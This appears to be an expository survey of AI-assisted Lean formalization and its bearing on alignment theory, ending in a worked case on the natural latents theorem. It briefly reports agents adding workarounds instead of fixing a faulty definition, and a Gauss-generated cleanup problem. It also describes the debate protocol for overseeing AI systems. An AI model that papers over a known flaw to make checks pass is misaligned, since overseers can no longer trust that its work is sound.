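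When asked for a cohomology interface, the agents moved the scattered facts about cohomology into one file, which made the later proofs much cleaner. But they simply added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. They did better with the interface for dimension, a simpler concept.

An agent can check whether it has removed an old name or generalized a theorem, but not whether a definition will suit theorems that nobody has written yet. Ilin and Nugent therefore advise experts to spend their limited time on definitions, theorem statements and overall organization, and to give agents narrow refactoring tasks. Their evidence comes from one theorem and one reviewer, who was also an author, and much stronger models have appeared since.

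The sphere-packing team had a similar experience with Gauss. Hariharan and colleagues report that generating the proof was easier than cleaning up the code. Gauss had introduced many small definitions with little or no interface, and it often repeated a pattern instead of turning it into a lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved that 4 = 2 + 2 or re-proved special cases of theorems in Mathlib.

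Some of this cleaning may soon be automatic. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system that breaks a generated proof into reusable lemmas. So far it has worked only on competition-style proofs, and it can't change existing definitions or reorganize a project's files.

### Formalizing whole theories

Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers should aim to formalize whole libraries automatically instead of translating one statement at a time. They picture a theory as a tower. In Euclidean geometry, the bottom layer contains primitive notions, such as points, and the axioms about them. Angles and triangles come next, followed by notation, lemmas and tactics, with theorems such as Pythagoras's at the top. The best method they knew of translated 71.4% of the top-layer statements correctly,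 but people had written all the layers below, and no method had attempted to produce those.

In response to the objection that Gauss had already formalized major theorems from blueprints, they argue that it relied on Mathlib and detailed human plans, and that a new field would have neither. In the longer run, they hope machines will search large formal libraries for recurring patterns and turn them into new concepts, as algebraists did with groups and rings. Machines would then be designing libraries as well as filling them, but existing methods fall far short of this.

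Two other groups tried to formalize entire textbooks. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, worked on a logic textbook from scratch, without Mathlib. AI agents first mapped the book's concepts and planned how to express each one in Lean. They then wrote the basic types, the other definitions and the theorem statements, in that order, and tried to fill in the proofs. Before proving anything that depended on a declaration, they searched for counterexamples to it. The result, LCS-Bench, has 4,076 declarations and 85,000 lines of Lean.

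It also took about six person-months of work by experts, who tracked more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. One mistake was in the rule for proving that something holds for every x. A proof can do this by showing that it holds for y, provided that y is arbitrary. The book states this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the incomplete rule, even though it would have allowed a proof to assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. Agents later kept failing to prove a theorem that used the rule, and they could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. In cases like this, agents tended to add workarounds instead of fixing the cause, so people had to find the mistake and have everything that depended on it redone.

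Feng and colleagues report proving 86% of the theorems and lemmas but count only 81 of 145 as fully machine-verified. This is probably because many of the others have their own proofs but rely on unproved results.

They also turned the library into a benchmark. Models received one item from the book at a time, along with the Lean code it depends on. The best of the 17 models tested formalized 20.3% of the items correctly. That figure understates what the models could do, because an answer had to match the experts' version almost exactly, so a different but equally good definition would usually fail. The newest models were not tested.

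Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used far less human help and formalized far more material. Their system, AutoformBot, organizes many agents like a software team, in which one plans the work, others formalize single statements in separate copies of the project, and reviewers decide what to merge. Three AI judges grade each statement for faithfulness, the integrity of its proof and the quality of its code, and a statement needs at least 3 out of 5 from each. AutoformBot spent about a week on each of 26 textbooks. It produced about 500,000 lines of Lean and formalized 2,855 of 4,007 statements, or 71%. The share ranged from 40% for a course on Lie groups to 99% for real analysis, much of which is already in Mathlib. The share was also 71% for a course on the theory of computation, which is closer to the mathematics of debate.

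Rammal and colleagues concede that the agents' code is worse than what experts write. The agents sometimes replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified one, which spoiled every statement that used it. Mathematicians who reviewed the formalization of a short combinatorics text found most of it solid, but the proofs of the last two results relied on added axioms. The formalization also defined a set of Young diagrams in two different ways, the second of which made a proof easier. It compiled with Lean 4.28 but not 4.30, and the files were inconvenient to use elsewhere.

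AutoformBot formalized each book separately, so two books may well define the same object in incompatible ways. *AutoformBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, has a similar limit because it gives agents a separate workspace for each problem. Its developers say the next step is to test whether agents notice that several results need the same missing theory and build it only once.

### Testing definitions on later theorems

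Reusability is hard to grade directly, but researchers can test it by giving someone a set of definitions and checking whether they can state later theorems with it. Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) did this for eight theories in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*. One was the price of anarchy, a part of game theory that measures how much a group loses when everyone acts selfishly. Five models each wrote two sets of definitions for every theory. Another agent then used each set to state about 50 further results, from basic properties to recent research. A set failed if any result forced the agent to revise a definition, build a wrapper around it or state the result unfaithfully.

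When the models worked from textbook passages, 40% of the sets passed. The best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, with half of each model's sets passing. Pan and colleagues then rewrote the informal definitions so that each one introduced a single object and stated its assumptions and edge cases. The pass rate rose to 77.5%, and all 16 of Claude Fable 5.1's sets passed.

That is much better than 1 good definition in 62, but the two studies measured different things. The vanishing-theorem agent invented most of its definitions to get through a proof, and an expert judged them by Mathlib's standards. Pan and colleagues asked for the central definitions of a theory, and an inelegant definition could pass.

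The gain from rewriting came entirely from better prose. This suggests that alignment theorists could do some of the most valuable preparation now without writing any Lean. However, Pan and colleagues used the later theorems to decide which edge cases and assumptions to include. Researchers in a young field don't have later theorems to work from, although they can make better guesses than an outsider.

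A model can also catch many bad definitions early. When it saw only the definitions, it correctly predicted whether a set would pass in 65% of cases, compared with 62% for accepting every set. After an agent stated some basic properties in Lean, without proving them, the model was right in 85% of cases and caught 73% of the bad sets. This added only 11% to the cost of writing the definitions.

### Regenerating a library instead of maintaining it

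If machines can write proofs cheaply, perhaps nobody needs to maintain them. Reusable design is valuable largely because rewriting a library used to take years. Recent projects cost 8 to 60 cents a line, so replacing 5,000 lines at that rate would cost $400 to $3,000. A group that changed its definition of a game could have agents rewrite everything that depended on the old one. Complete replacement may not be necessary, since *EconCSLib* reports that AI tools are already useful for adapting proofs after someone revises a definition.

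According to the blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, Mathlib maintainers Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library for messy code, called "merely true", which would accept code regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. It would also save Mathlib's reviewers some work. Ilin and Nugent agree that messy code can be useful in a large collection that agents search for facts, though not in a library that people curate. David Bessis predicts in *the fall of the theorem economy* that formal mathematics will split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", proofs that nobody has ever understood.

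The case for regenerating a proof is strong when someone only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The statement of the vanishing theorem, like that of Fermat's Last Theorem, uses none of the agent's own definitions, so a reader can ignore the 61 poor ones. If a new version of Lean breaks the proof, an agent can write another.

The case for regenerating a library is weaker in alignment theory, where the theorems are usually about new definitions and an expert has to read each new version of them. If a theory has ten such definitions and each takes half an hour to check, every regeneration takes five hours of expert time, however cheap computing becomes. It would be better to keep the definitions that appear in the main theorems fixed and regenerate only the proofs and anything used only inside them.

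Regeneration also makes it harder for people to combine their results. If one group proves a theorem about `TableGame` and another proves one about `Game`, nobody can use both in the same proof without a bridge between the definitions. AI provers can build these bridges when the definitions are equivalent, so this matters less than it used to. But twenty groups with twenty definitions could need 190 bridges, one for each pair, while a shared definition would need at most twenty.

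Clutter seems to make a library harder for models to use too. When Feng and colleagues added related but irrelevant declarations to the code they gave models, every model they tested did worse. The models had no tools, and an agent that can search a library may do better. Pan and colleagues cite a study of ordinary software in which agents' success rates were up to 13.1% lower when they built on code written by agents instead of people.

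Design still matters for shared definitions, but people may not always have to do it. The evidence for a lasting human role comes mostly from models of early 2026. By September, the best model was writing usable definitions every time it received clear descriptions, but it still needed someone to say precisely what each concept covers, with later uses in mind. People working on a theory are well placed to do this while they are still the ones deciding the theory's direction.

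Researchers may also want to formalize theory by hand for its own sake. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the sphere-packing formalization on its own "close to worthless", because the participants wanted understanding and reusable libraries, not certainty. A correct regenerated library doesn't improve their understanding if nobody reads it. But Avigad's verdict on the bare proof is too harsh for alignment theory, because far fewer people have checked its results and even an ugly formal proof can settle whether one of them is true.

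## Which parts of alignment theory are already formal

Alignment theory borrows from logic, game theory, learning theory and complexity theory, and Lean libraries cover these fields very unevenly. A few results from alignment theory itself also have Lean proofs. One of these proofs, for a theorem about debate, dates from 2023, before AI systems could do much of the formalization.

### A debate protocol

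In November 2023 Geoffrey Irving, then at Google DeepMind, published a Lean proof of a theorem from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The theorem is about checking a long task that depends on human judgment at many points. One example in the paper is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which someone must decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree, so the theorem treats each judgment as a yes-or-no answer that has some probability of being yes.

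Nobody could check every step of a very long task, so two AI systems debate it before a judge. In the Lean code, the debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is Vera.

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. If Bob accepts this number, the protocol draws an answer with that probability and moves on.
3. If Bob challenges it, Vera puts that one question to people many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close to the stated probability, and otherwise Bob wins.
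4. If Bob never challenges, the last answer decides the debate.

If doing the task honestly would lead to "yes" with a probability of more than 2/3, Alice can win at least 3/5 of the time by being honest, whatever Bob does. If the probability is below 1/3, Bob can do the same, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

Small errors could add up over a long task, so the theorem also limits how sensitive the outcome may be to them. If shifting the probability of every judgment by at most δ shifts the outcome's probability by at most Kδ, Vera needs a number of judgments proportional to K², however many steps the task has. The constant is so large that, with K = 1, the protocol in the paper requires about 20 million judgments on the disputed question. It would therefore save human effort only on even larger tasks. The Lean version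 has different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure which to trust to use the Lean ones.

The Lean theorem covers less than the one in the paper. It counts only the questions each player asks and ignores memory and all other computing time, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page in Lean's package index, Reservoir. But it assumes slightly less about sensitivity, which makes that part of the theorem a little stronger.

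Even a correct statement can puzzle an expert from another field. When Irving announced the result, Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving explained that they were probabilities of success and only needed to exceed 1/2. The paper gives the soundness as 2/5 because it defines soundness as the probability that a false claim is accepted, rather than the probability that the honest side wins.

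Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step", but hoped that later results could build on the code. Anyone who wants to do that now would first have to connect Irving's type for probability distributions to Mathlib's. Irving wrote a new type, limited to distributions with finitely many outcomes, because Mathlib's kept requiring proofs that expected values exist. The code also depends on an old version of Mathlib, listed as 4.8.0 in Reservoir's *debate*, whereas a newer Lean library was using Lean 4.28 by February 2026.

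Meanwhile, the theory has changed. A dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce an argument that an honest one could refute only with an exponential amount of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a different protocol to avoid this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* drops the second debater because two AI systems may not be equally able and both may be untruthful.

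Some questions don't fit the 2023 definition. *lunatic at large's shortform* gives the example of whether a submarine will be watertight at a depth of one kilometer. A simulation at an extremely fine resolution would settle this but take ten thousand years. Each debater could instead name a resolution beyond which they claim the answer will stay in their favor, and the judge would run the simulation at the finer of the two. This debate is about the limit of an endless series of computations, whereas the Lean theorem covers one computation with a fixed number of steps.

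### Provability logic

Agent foundations relies heavily on Löb's theorem, by which a theory that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can already prove X. Two programs can therefore cooperate without trusting each other if each cooperates exactly when it is provable that the other will.

1. If it is provable that both cooperate, then it is provable of each one separately.
2. By their definitions, both then cooperate.
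3. So the theory proves "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves that both cooperate.

A Lean library called Foundation contains Löb's theorem and much of the surrounding logic. Its main developers describe it in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026). It includes complete proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the second of which states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. People had formalized versions of these theorems since 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier full version that works entirely within arithmetic. According to *FormalizedFormalLogic/Foundation*, a page of personal notes on Scrapbox, the library had 19,755 lines of code in 114 files in November 2024. By some point in 2025 it had 269 files.

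Foundation also shows how small interfaces make a library reusable. Saitou and Noguchi first list a few conditions that any notion of "provable" should satisfy, such as that whatever is provable is provably provable. They derive Löb's theorem from these conditions and the existence of self-referential sentences. They then construct "provable in arithmetic" as an explicit formula and show that it meets the conditions, so someone who needs Löb's theorem never has to look at the formula.

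Two further theorems matter for programs that reason about one another. Solovay proved that the theorems of a simple logic called GL are exactly the general laws of provability in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. The fixed-point theorem for GL covers definitions of the form "p holds exactly when A holds", where A mentions p only inside claims about what is provable. Every such definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. A program that acts on what it can prove about its own behavior therefore has a definite outcome, which can be worked out in GL without any arithmetic.

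People wrote the main proofs without AI. They finished both incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025. Later, Noguchi used Claude to help formalize a classification of all the logics that describe what one theory can prove about provability in another. Noguchi planned the argument, wrote the formal statements and suggested tactics, and Claude filled in the proofs. That theorem and a reorganization of the code took about three weeks. (The two also had a language model formalize a famous result that Peano arithmetic can't prove a certain theorem about sequences of numbers. The code has no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but they don't count it as a result because people are still checking its definitions.)

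Foundation has gaps that affect alignment theory. Work on whether an agent can trust its own future reasoning uses reflection principles, which state that whatever a theory proves is true. Foundation doesn't yet have the general tools for these, and two of its theorems still have incomplete proofs (marked `sorry`), one of them for this reason. Real programs also have to stop searching for a proof at some point, so results about proofs of limited length matter too. Foundation has some, which Saitou and Noguchi regard as a first step. Duclaux and colleagues went further in their work on programs that read each other's source code.

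### Learning theory

Statistical learning theory studies when a system that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. The Lean library FormalSLT covers many of its standard tools, including several ways to measure how flexible a class of predictors is. According to *From Agents to Axioms*, the library has 45 modules, 20,080 lines, and 412 theorems and lemmas.

AI agents did much of the work on FormalSLT. In a run of just under 62 hours in May 2026, they proposed 67 changes, of which the project accepted 60. Each change had to compile, pass checks for bad practices such as unfinished proofs, and use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. These requirements don't test what the definitions mean, so anyone building on FormalSLT would still have to read the definitions.

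Other groups have formalized results in neighboring areas. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a formal version of empirical process theory, which modern proofs in learning theory often need, and cites Lean work on optimization and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning work is probably the most relevant to Kosoy's theory, because in both, an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### Games and commitment

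*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, July 2026) proves Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. The code has 4,768 lines in five files.

A player with three options chooses three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible choices form a triangle. With more options, they form its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex. Nash's proof constructs a continuous map on everyone's choices that leaves a point unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point exists. To prove Brouwer's theorem for a simplex, Lyu and Li lay a grid over it and label each grid point with a coordinate that the map does not reduce. A counting argument shows that some small group of points has a suitable set of labels. As the grid gets finer, these groups shrink toward a point that the map leaves unchanged.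 Lyu and Li gave each stage its own named lemmas, so others can reuse Brouwer's theorem without the game theory.

Checking a proposed equilibrium in one game is much easier than proving that every game has one. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) checks proposed equilibria for a trading card game. An ordinary Python program generates the candidates, and Lean checks the necessary inequalities with exact fractions.

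*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* is closer to alignment. It concerns the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky for anyone who tries it alone. The players act through a verified program and declare in advance whether they will cooperate. Declaring cooperation is then never worse than the alternative, and mutual cooperation is the only Pareto-efficient equilibrium. The formalization proves both results for any number of players and derives the two-player case from them.

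The result depends on the declarations being truthful, which no proof about the game can establish. The Lean code therefore states this as a separate, named assumption. It also includes one example that satisfies the assumption and one that violates it, showing that the assumption can hold but is not trivially true.

### The missing building blocks

In early 2025 an undergraduate who posts as "lunatic at large" urged alignment theorists to write formal definitions before strong AI provers arrived, and then tried to start a shared library of them. Most of the objects the library needed were missing from Lean. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* lists probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria among them. The project soon became too big for one student working over a winter break.

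Nash equilibria have now been formalized in Lean, both by Lyu and Li and in a proof that ByteDance's Seed Prover submitted to Lean's public benchmark. But Lyu and Li's code is separate from Mathlib, and the commitment theorem is in another project. Game theory in Lean still lacks a definition of a game that all these results use.

Computational complexity has been slower to be formalized. CSLib, a library started in 2025, is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in *CSLib* (February 2026) that the library covered several kinds of automata, ways of defining what programs do, and a few sorting and searching algorithms. By May, *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026) also listed computability among the library's subjects. Complexity theory was planned for 2027. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one systematic formalization of algorithmic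 complexity in Lean, Irving's debate code.

In CSLib's first method for measuring running time, each program returns its result along with a count of its steps, and the programmer marks which steps to count. This is enough to show that merge sort needs at most about n log n comparisons for a list of n items. But if the programmer forgets a mark, the algorithm looks faster than it is. In Irving's code, queries to the judge can't go uncounted this way, because a program can make them only through a special instruction.

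Counting steps also can't show that no algorithm solves a problem quickly. This matters for the newer work on debate, where a central worry is that an argument may have a flaw that no efficient debater could find. Formalizing that work would require a precise definition of an efficient program and theorems about all such programs.

Causal models and natural latents both use probabilistic networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others. Each variable must be independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given the variables with arrows into it. Mathlib already defines conditional independence, so a formalizer could state this condition in a few lines. The harder part is proving the lemmas people need to use the definition, especially the rules for reading other independences off the diagram.

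### What other theories would need

Logical induction could draw on several of these libraries. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical sentences. It sets the prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The proof that such prices exist uses Brouwer's theorem. With finitely many sentences, each priced between 0 and 1, the possible prices form a cube, which is a product of one-dimensional simplices. Lyu and Li also proved Brouwer's theorem for products of simplices. Foundation has the formal theories whose theorems the algorithm learns. The traders are harder to formalize because of the polynomial-time limit on their strategies.

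AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Mathlib already has computable functions. Which environments count as simpler depends on the universal computer chosen, so the theorems in a good formalization would hold for any reasonable choice. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and prepares for the worst of them. Mathlib has the necessary measure theory and convex geometry, but a formalizer would have to build the theory of learning from them.

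The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the work needed for a usable formal version of each area.

| Area | Ingredients available | Are the definitions stable? | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | Finite sums and probability in Mathlib | Yes, for a single decision | Very small: about an afternoon |
| Cooperation by proof | Löb's theorem, GL and its fixed-point theorem in Foundation; Duclaux and colleagues' work | Yes, if programs can search for proofs without limit; less so with limits | Small |
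| Games and commitment | Nash's theorem and the stag hunt result, in separate projects | Yes | Small: mainly a shared definition of a game |
| Causal models | Conditional independence in Mathlib | Yes for the basic models, less so for models of agents | Medium: networks and their interface |
| Debate | The 2023 protocol, on an old version of Mathlib | No | Medium for one protocol, large for the theory |
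| AIXI | Computable functions and probability in Mathlib | Mostly, apart from the choice of universal computer | Medium to large |
| Logical induction | Brouwer's theorem, formal theories in Foundation | Yes | Large: polynomial-time traders and a long proof |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Measure theory and convexity in Mathlib, some learning theory in FormalSLT | No | Large |

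## A worked case: the natural latents theorem

The natural latents theorem needed none of the missing libraries, because its statement uses only finite sums and logarithms. In August 2026 David Lorell, who works on natural latents with John Wentworth, published a Lean proof of it after a month of work with language models. The two had announced a pen-and-paper proof a year earlier, but it was wrong. This is the clearest test so far of AI formalization on an alignment result, because people had also tried hard to prove the theorem and one of them had written a formal statement by hand.

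### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses but nobody observes directly, such as the temperature in a model of gas molecules. Two agents can make identical predictions with quite different latents, so agreement on predictions does not guarantee that they share any concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent's latent is guaranteed to translate into another's.

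Take two observable variables, X and Y. A natural latent over them satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, X carries no further information about Y.
- **Redundancy:** X alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is Y alone.

Temperature is a natural latent if X and Y are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium. Someone could work out the temperature from either part alone, and once they know it, the state of one part gives no further information about the other.

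Suppose that Alice's latent is natural and that Bob's satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then contain everything X and Y have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from X alone or from Y alone, so Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, suppose that Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Bob could use X itself, because X and Y are trivially independent given X, or he could use Y. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X and also of Y, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice is a person and Bob an AI system, the theorem describes which human concepts are sure to have a counterpart in the AI's model.

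### From stochastic to deterministic

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theory measures how far a latent falls short, in bits. I(A;B|C) is the amount that A reveals about B, on average, to someone who already knows C. H(A|C) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows C. There are two ways to score a latent:

- The stochastic error of V is I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X).
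- The deterministic error of Γ is I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

The first term in each measures the failure of mediation, and the others measure the failure of redundancy. The stochastic version has a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that someone who knows Y learns little more about V from X, even if V remains uncertain.

For example, let X and Y be strings of 20 random bits that share their first ten bits and whose other bits are independent. The ten shared bits have zero error on both scores. If V consists of those ten bits and an unrelated coin toss, its stochastic error is still zero, but neither X nor Y determines the coin toss, so the deterministic version of the redundancy condition fails. In this case, dropping the coin toss from V fixes the problem.

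Researchers would like to do this in general. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), in which Wentworth and Lorell announced their first proof, says that stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the translation theorem needs deterministic ones. The theorem that Lorell eventually proved in Lean connects the two. There is a constant C, the same for every distribution, such that for any X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y has a deterministic error of at most C times the stochastic error of any latent V.

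If the latent Γ is a function of X and Y, then H(Γ|Y) equals I(Γ;X|Y), so the two scores are equal. The theorem therefore limits how much randomness can improve a latent's score.

It can gain something. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Latent | I(X;Y\|V) | I(V;X\|Y) | I(V;Y\|X) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
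| A copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A random summary | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.269 |

If X and Y agree, the random summary takes their common value with probability 0.96 and the opposite value otherwise. If they disagree, a fair coin toss determines its value. Its total error is well below that of the other two.

No function of X and Y does better than the copy. The four possible pairs of values form a square in which neighbors share either their X or their Y. A function that isn't constant divides the square into at least two groups, which separates at least two pairs of neighbors, and each separated pair adds 0.234 bits to the redundancy errors. So the lowest deterministic error is 0.469 bits, about 1.7 times that of the random summary, and C can't be smaller than that ratio.

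### The statement in Lean

Here is one way to write the theorem.

```lean
-- DEFINITION: the entropy of a finite distribution
noncomputable def ent {A : Type} [Fintype A] (p : A → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  ∑ a, Real.negMulLog (p a)

-- DEFINITION: the total error, from the joint distribution of X, Y and a latent
noncomputable def err {a b m : ℕ} (r : Fin a → Fin b → Fin m → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  2 * ent (fun s : Fin a × Fin b => ∑ v, r s.1 s.2 v)
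  + 2 * ent (fun s : Fin a × Fin m => ∑ y, r s.1 y s.2)
  + 2 * ent (fun s : Fin b × Fin m => ∑ x, r x s.1 s.2)
  - 3 * ent (fun s : Fin a × Fin b × Fin m => r s.1 s.2.1 s.2.2)
  - ent (fun x => ∑ y, ∑ v, r x y v)
  - ent (fun y => ∑ x, ∑ v, r x y v)
  - ent (fun v => ∑ x, ∑ y, r x y v)

-- STATEMENT
theorem stoch_to_det : ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ (a b : ℕ) (p : Fin a → Fin b → ℝ),
    (∀ x y, 0 ≤ p x y) → ∑ x, ∑ y, p x y = 1 →
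    ∃ (n : ℕ) (f : Fin a → Fin b → Fin n),
    ∀ (m : ℕ) (k : Fin a → Fin b → Fin m → ℝ),
      (∀ x y v, 0 ≤ k x y v) → (∀ x y, ∑ v, k x y v = 1) →
      err (fun x y g => if f x y = g then p x y else 0)
        ≤ C * err (fun x y v => p x y * k x y v) := by
  sorry
```

`p` is the distribution of X and Y, `f` is the deterministic latent, and `k` gives the probabilities of the random latent. The long formula is the sum of the three error terms, each written in terms of entropies. As a sanity check, a latent with a single possible value should have an error of I(X;Y).

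The order of the first line matters because if `∃ C` came after `p`, each distribution could have its own constant. The theorem would then add little to the easy case, in which some stochastic latent has an error of exactly zero. That version would be far easier for an AI to prove, and a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

### The proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. The proof they announced that August converts a latent with three errors of at most ε each into a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 9ε each. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result.

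In their proof, they first resampled the latent V, replacing it with a fresh draw that depended on only one of the observables. This reduced one of the redundancy errors to zero, and an earlier result of theirs supposedly showed that it could increase the other errors only by a limited factor. They then improved the new latent until no error could fall without another rising, and merged values that led to the same predictions, which left a deterministic latent.

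Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the prize, but the proof appeared first, so they decided to study it and improve the constant. They recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. The resampling result relied on an approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are close relative to their size. To make them close, the proof scaled both down together, which does not change their ratio. Scaling 0.2 and 0.1 down to 0.0002 and 0.0001, for example, almost removes the difference, but one is still twice the other.

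Both pairs of researchers had already seen numerical counterexamples and attributed them to rounding errors. One of the two who found the flaw spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the proof. With Lorell's help, they later found cases in which resampling made the error grow without limit, so the step could not be fixed, although the conjecture could still be true.

No one could have proved the resampling result in Lean, and trying to would probably have exposed the bad approximation before anyone built on it. This is a good reason to formalize early. Formalizing by hand may not have been quicker than the 20 hours of careful reading, but that reading happened only because two people wanted practice with these proofs, and most results in a small field never get such readers.

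Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture. A constant latent has an error of I(X;Y), a copy of X has an error of H(X|Y), and a copy of Y has an error of H(Y|X), so the best deterministic latent has an error no larger than the smallest of these three. They hoped to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of that smallest error. A commenter pointed out that this fails for strings that share half their bits. With 20-bit strings, all three errors are 10 bits, but a latent made up of the shared bits has an error of zero.

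Their numerical searches were more encouraging. When X and Y each had two values, the best deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one. They had a nearly complete proof of this for a fair coin and a noisy copy. With three values each, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

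### A month with language models

The proof took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to find and formalize one, similar to the approach of a group called Resolution. The result, posted on August 11, 2026, was a complete Lean proof with C = 1771. Lorell said the proved statement was stronger than the one the two had originally aimed for.

Other people had tried the same thing and failed. One spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable and got a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant, but did not trust it and asked for a Lean version. For a week the work always seemed a couple of sessions from completion. The person gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, still unable to tell how much of the proof was valid. Another person had used leftover tokens on the problem every week without success.

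So in the summer of 2026, language models could prove a hard theorem of this kind, but not reliably. The failed attempt also shows why a formal proof is worth more than a long informal one from the same model. Lorell's proof was at least as hard to follow, but Lean could check whether it was correct.

Contributors soon lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96, again with the help of language models. The contributor who announced the 96 was optimistic about reaching single digits. Lorell had guessed that the true value was about 1.84, because that number kept turning up in numerical tests, but another contributor then raised the lower bound on C to 1.948.

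The theorem is useful in practice only if its constant C is small enough. Suppose X and Y are two coin tosses and some stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1.771 bits, which is worthless because a constant latent never has an error above 1 bit in this case. With C = 96, the guarantee is 0.096 bits, well below that 1-bit limit.

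Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the whole project for one commenter and confirmed that the proof of the improved constant, 698, had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that 698 appeared only in an intermediate result. The main theorems that other files would import still used the old constant, 1771, in their statements.

### A stronger version that is false

One participant disliked using a total, since it lets a deterministic latent make up for worse mediation with better redundancy. They preferred a version in which Γ must mediate at least as well as V, so that I(X;Y|Γ) ≤ I(X;Y|V), and its redundancy errors must be at most a constant times V's.

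A commenter posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. X is again the coin toss and Y its noisy copy, which is wrong with probability q. The latent V reveals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank. With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the errors are as follows.

1. V is blank 90% of the time, and X and Y then share as much information as before. So I(X;Y|V) = 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478.
2. V reveals X the other 10% of the time, which is worth 0.469 bits to someone who knows only Y. So I(V;X|Y) = 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047.
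3. Y reveals nothing about V to someone who already knows X, so I(V;Y|X) = 0.

A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.531, which exceeds the cap of 0.478. Every other function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at least 0.469, by the argument about the square. The copy of X achieves this minimum with no mediation error. The ratio for the capped version is therefore 0.469/0.0469 = 10. In general the ratio is 1/λ, so it is 100 when λ = 0.01, and no constant factor can bound it for every distribution.

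The theorem about totals is unaffected. The copy of X has a total error of 0.469, which is 0.89 times V's 0.525, so the copy is the better latent by this measure.

The capped version fails because V can be a random choice between a constant and a copy, whereas a function of X and Y has to be one or the other. It fails only narrowly, since raising the cap by 0.053 bits in this example would allow the constant, whose redundancy errors are zero. If the cap let Γ's mediation error be up to twice V's, the ratio for this family of examples would stay below 2. The participant accepted the counterexample and started looking at a weaker version.

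A person can check the counterexample in a few minutes without Lean. Harwood and Gillen took days to find and verify the error in the 2025 proof, so a model that can quickly refute tempting conjectures may save theorists as much time as one that can prove theorems.

### A statement written by hand

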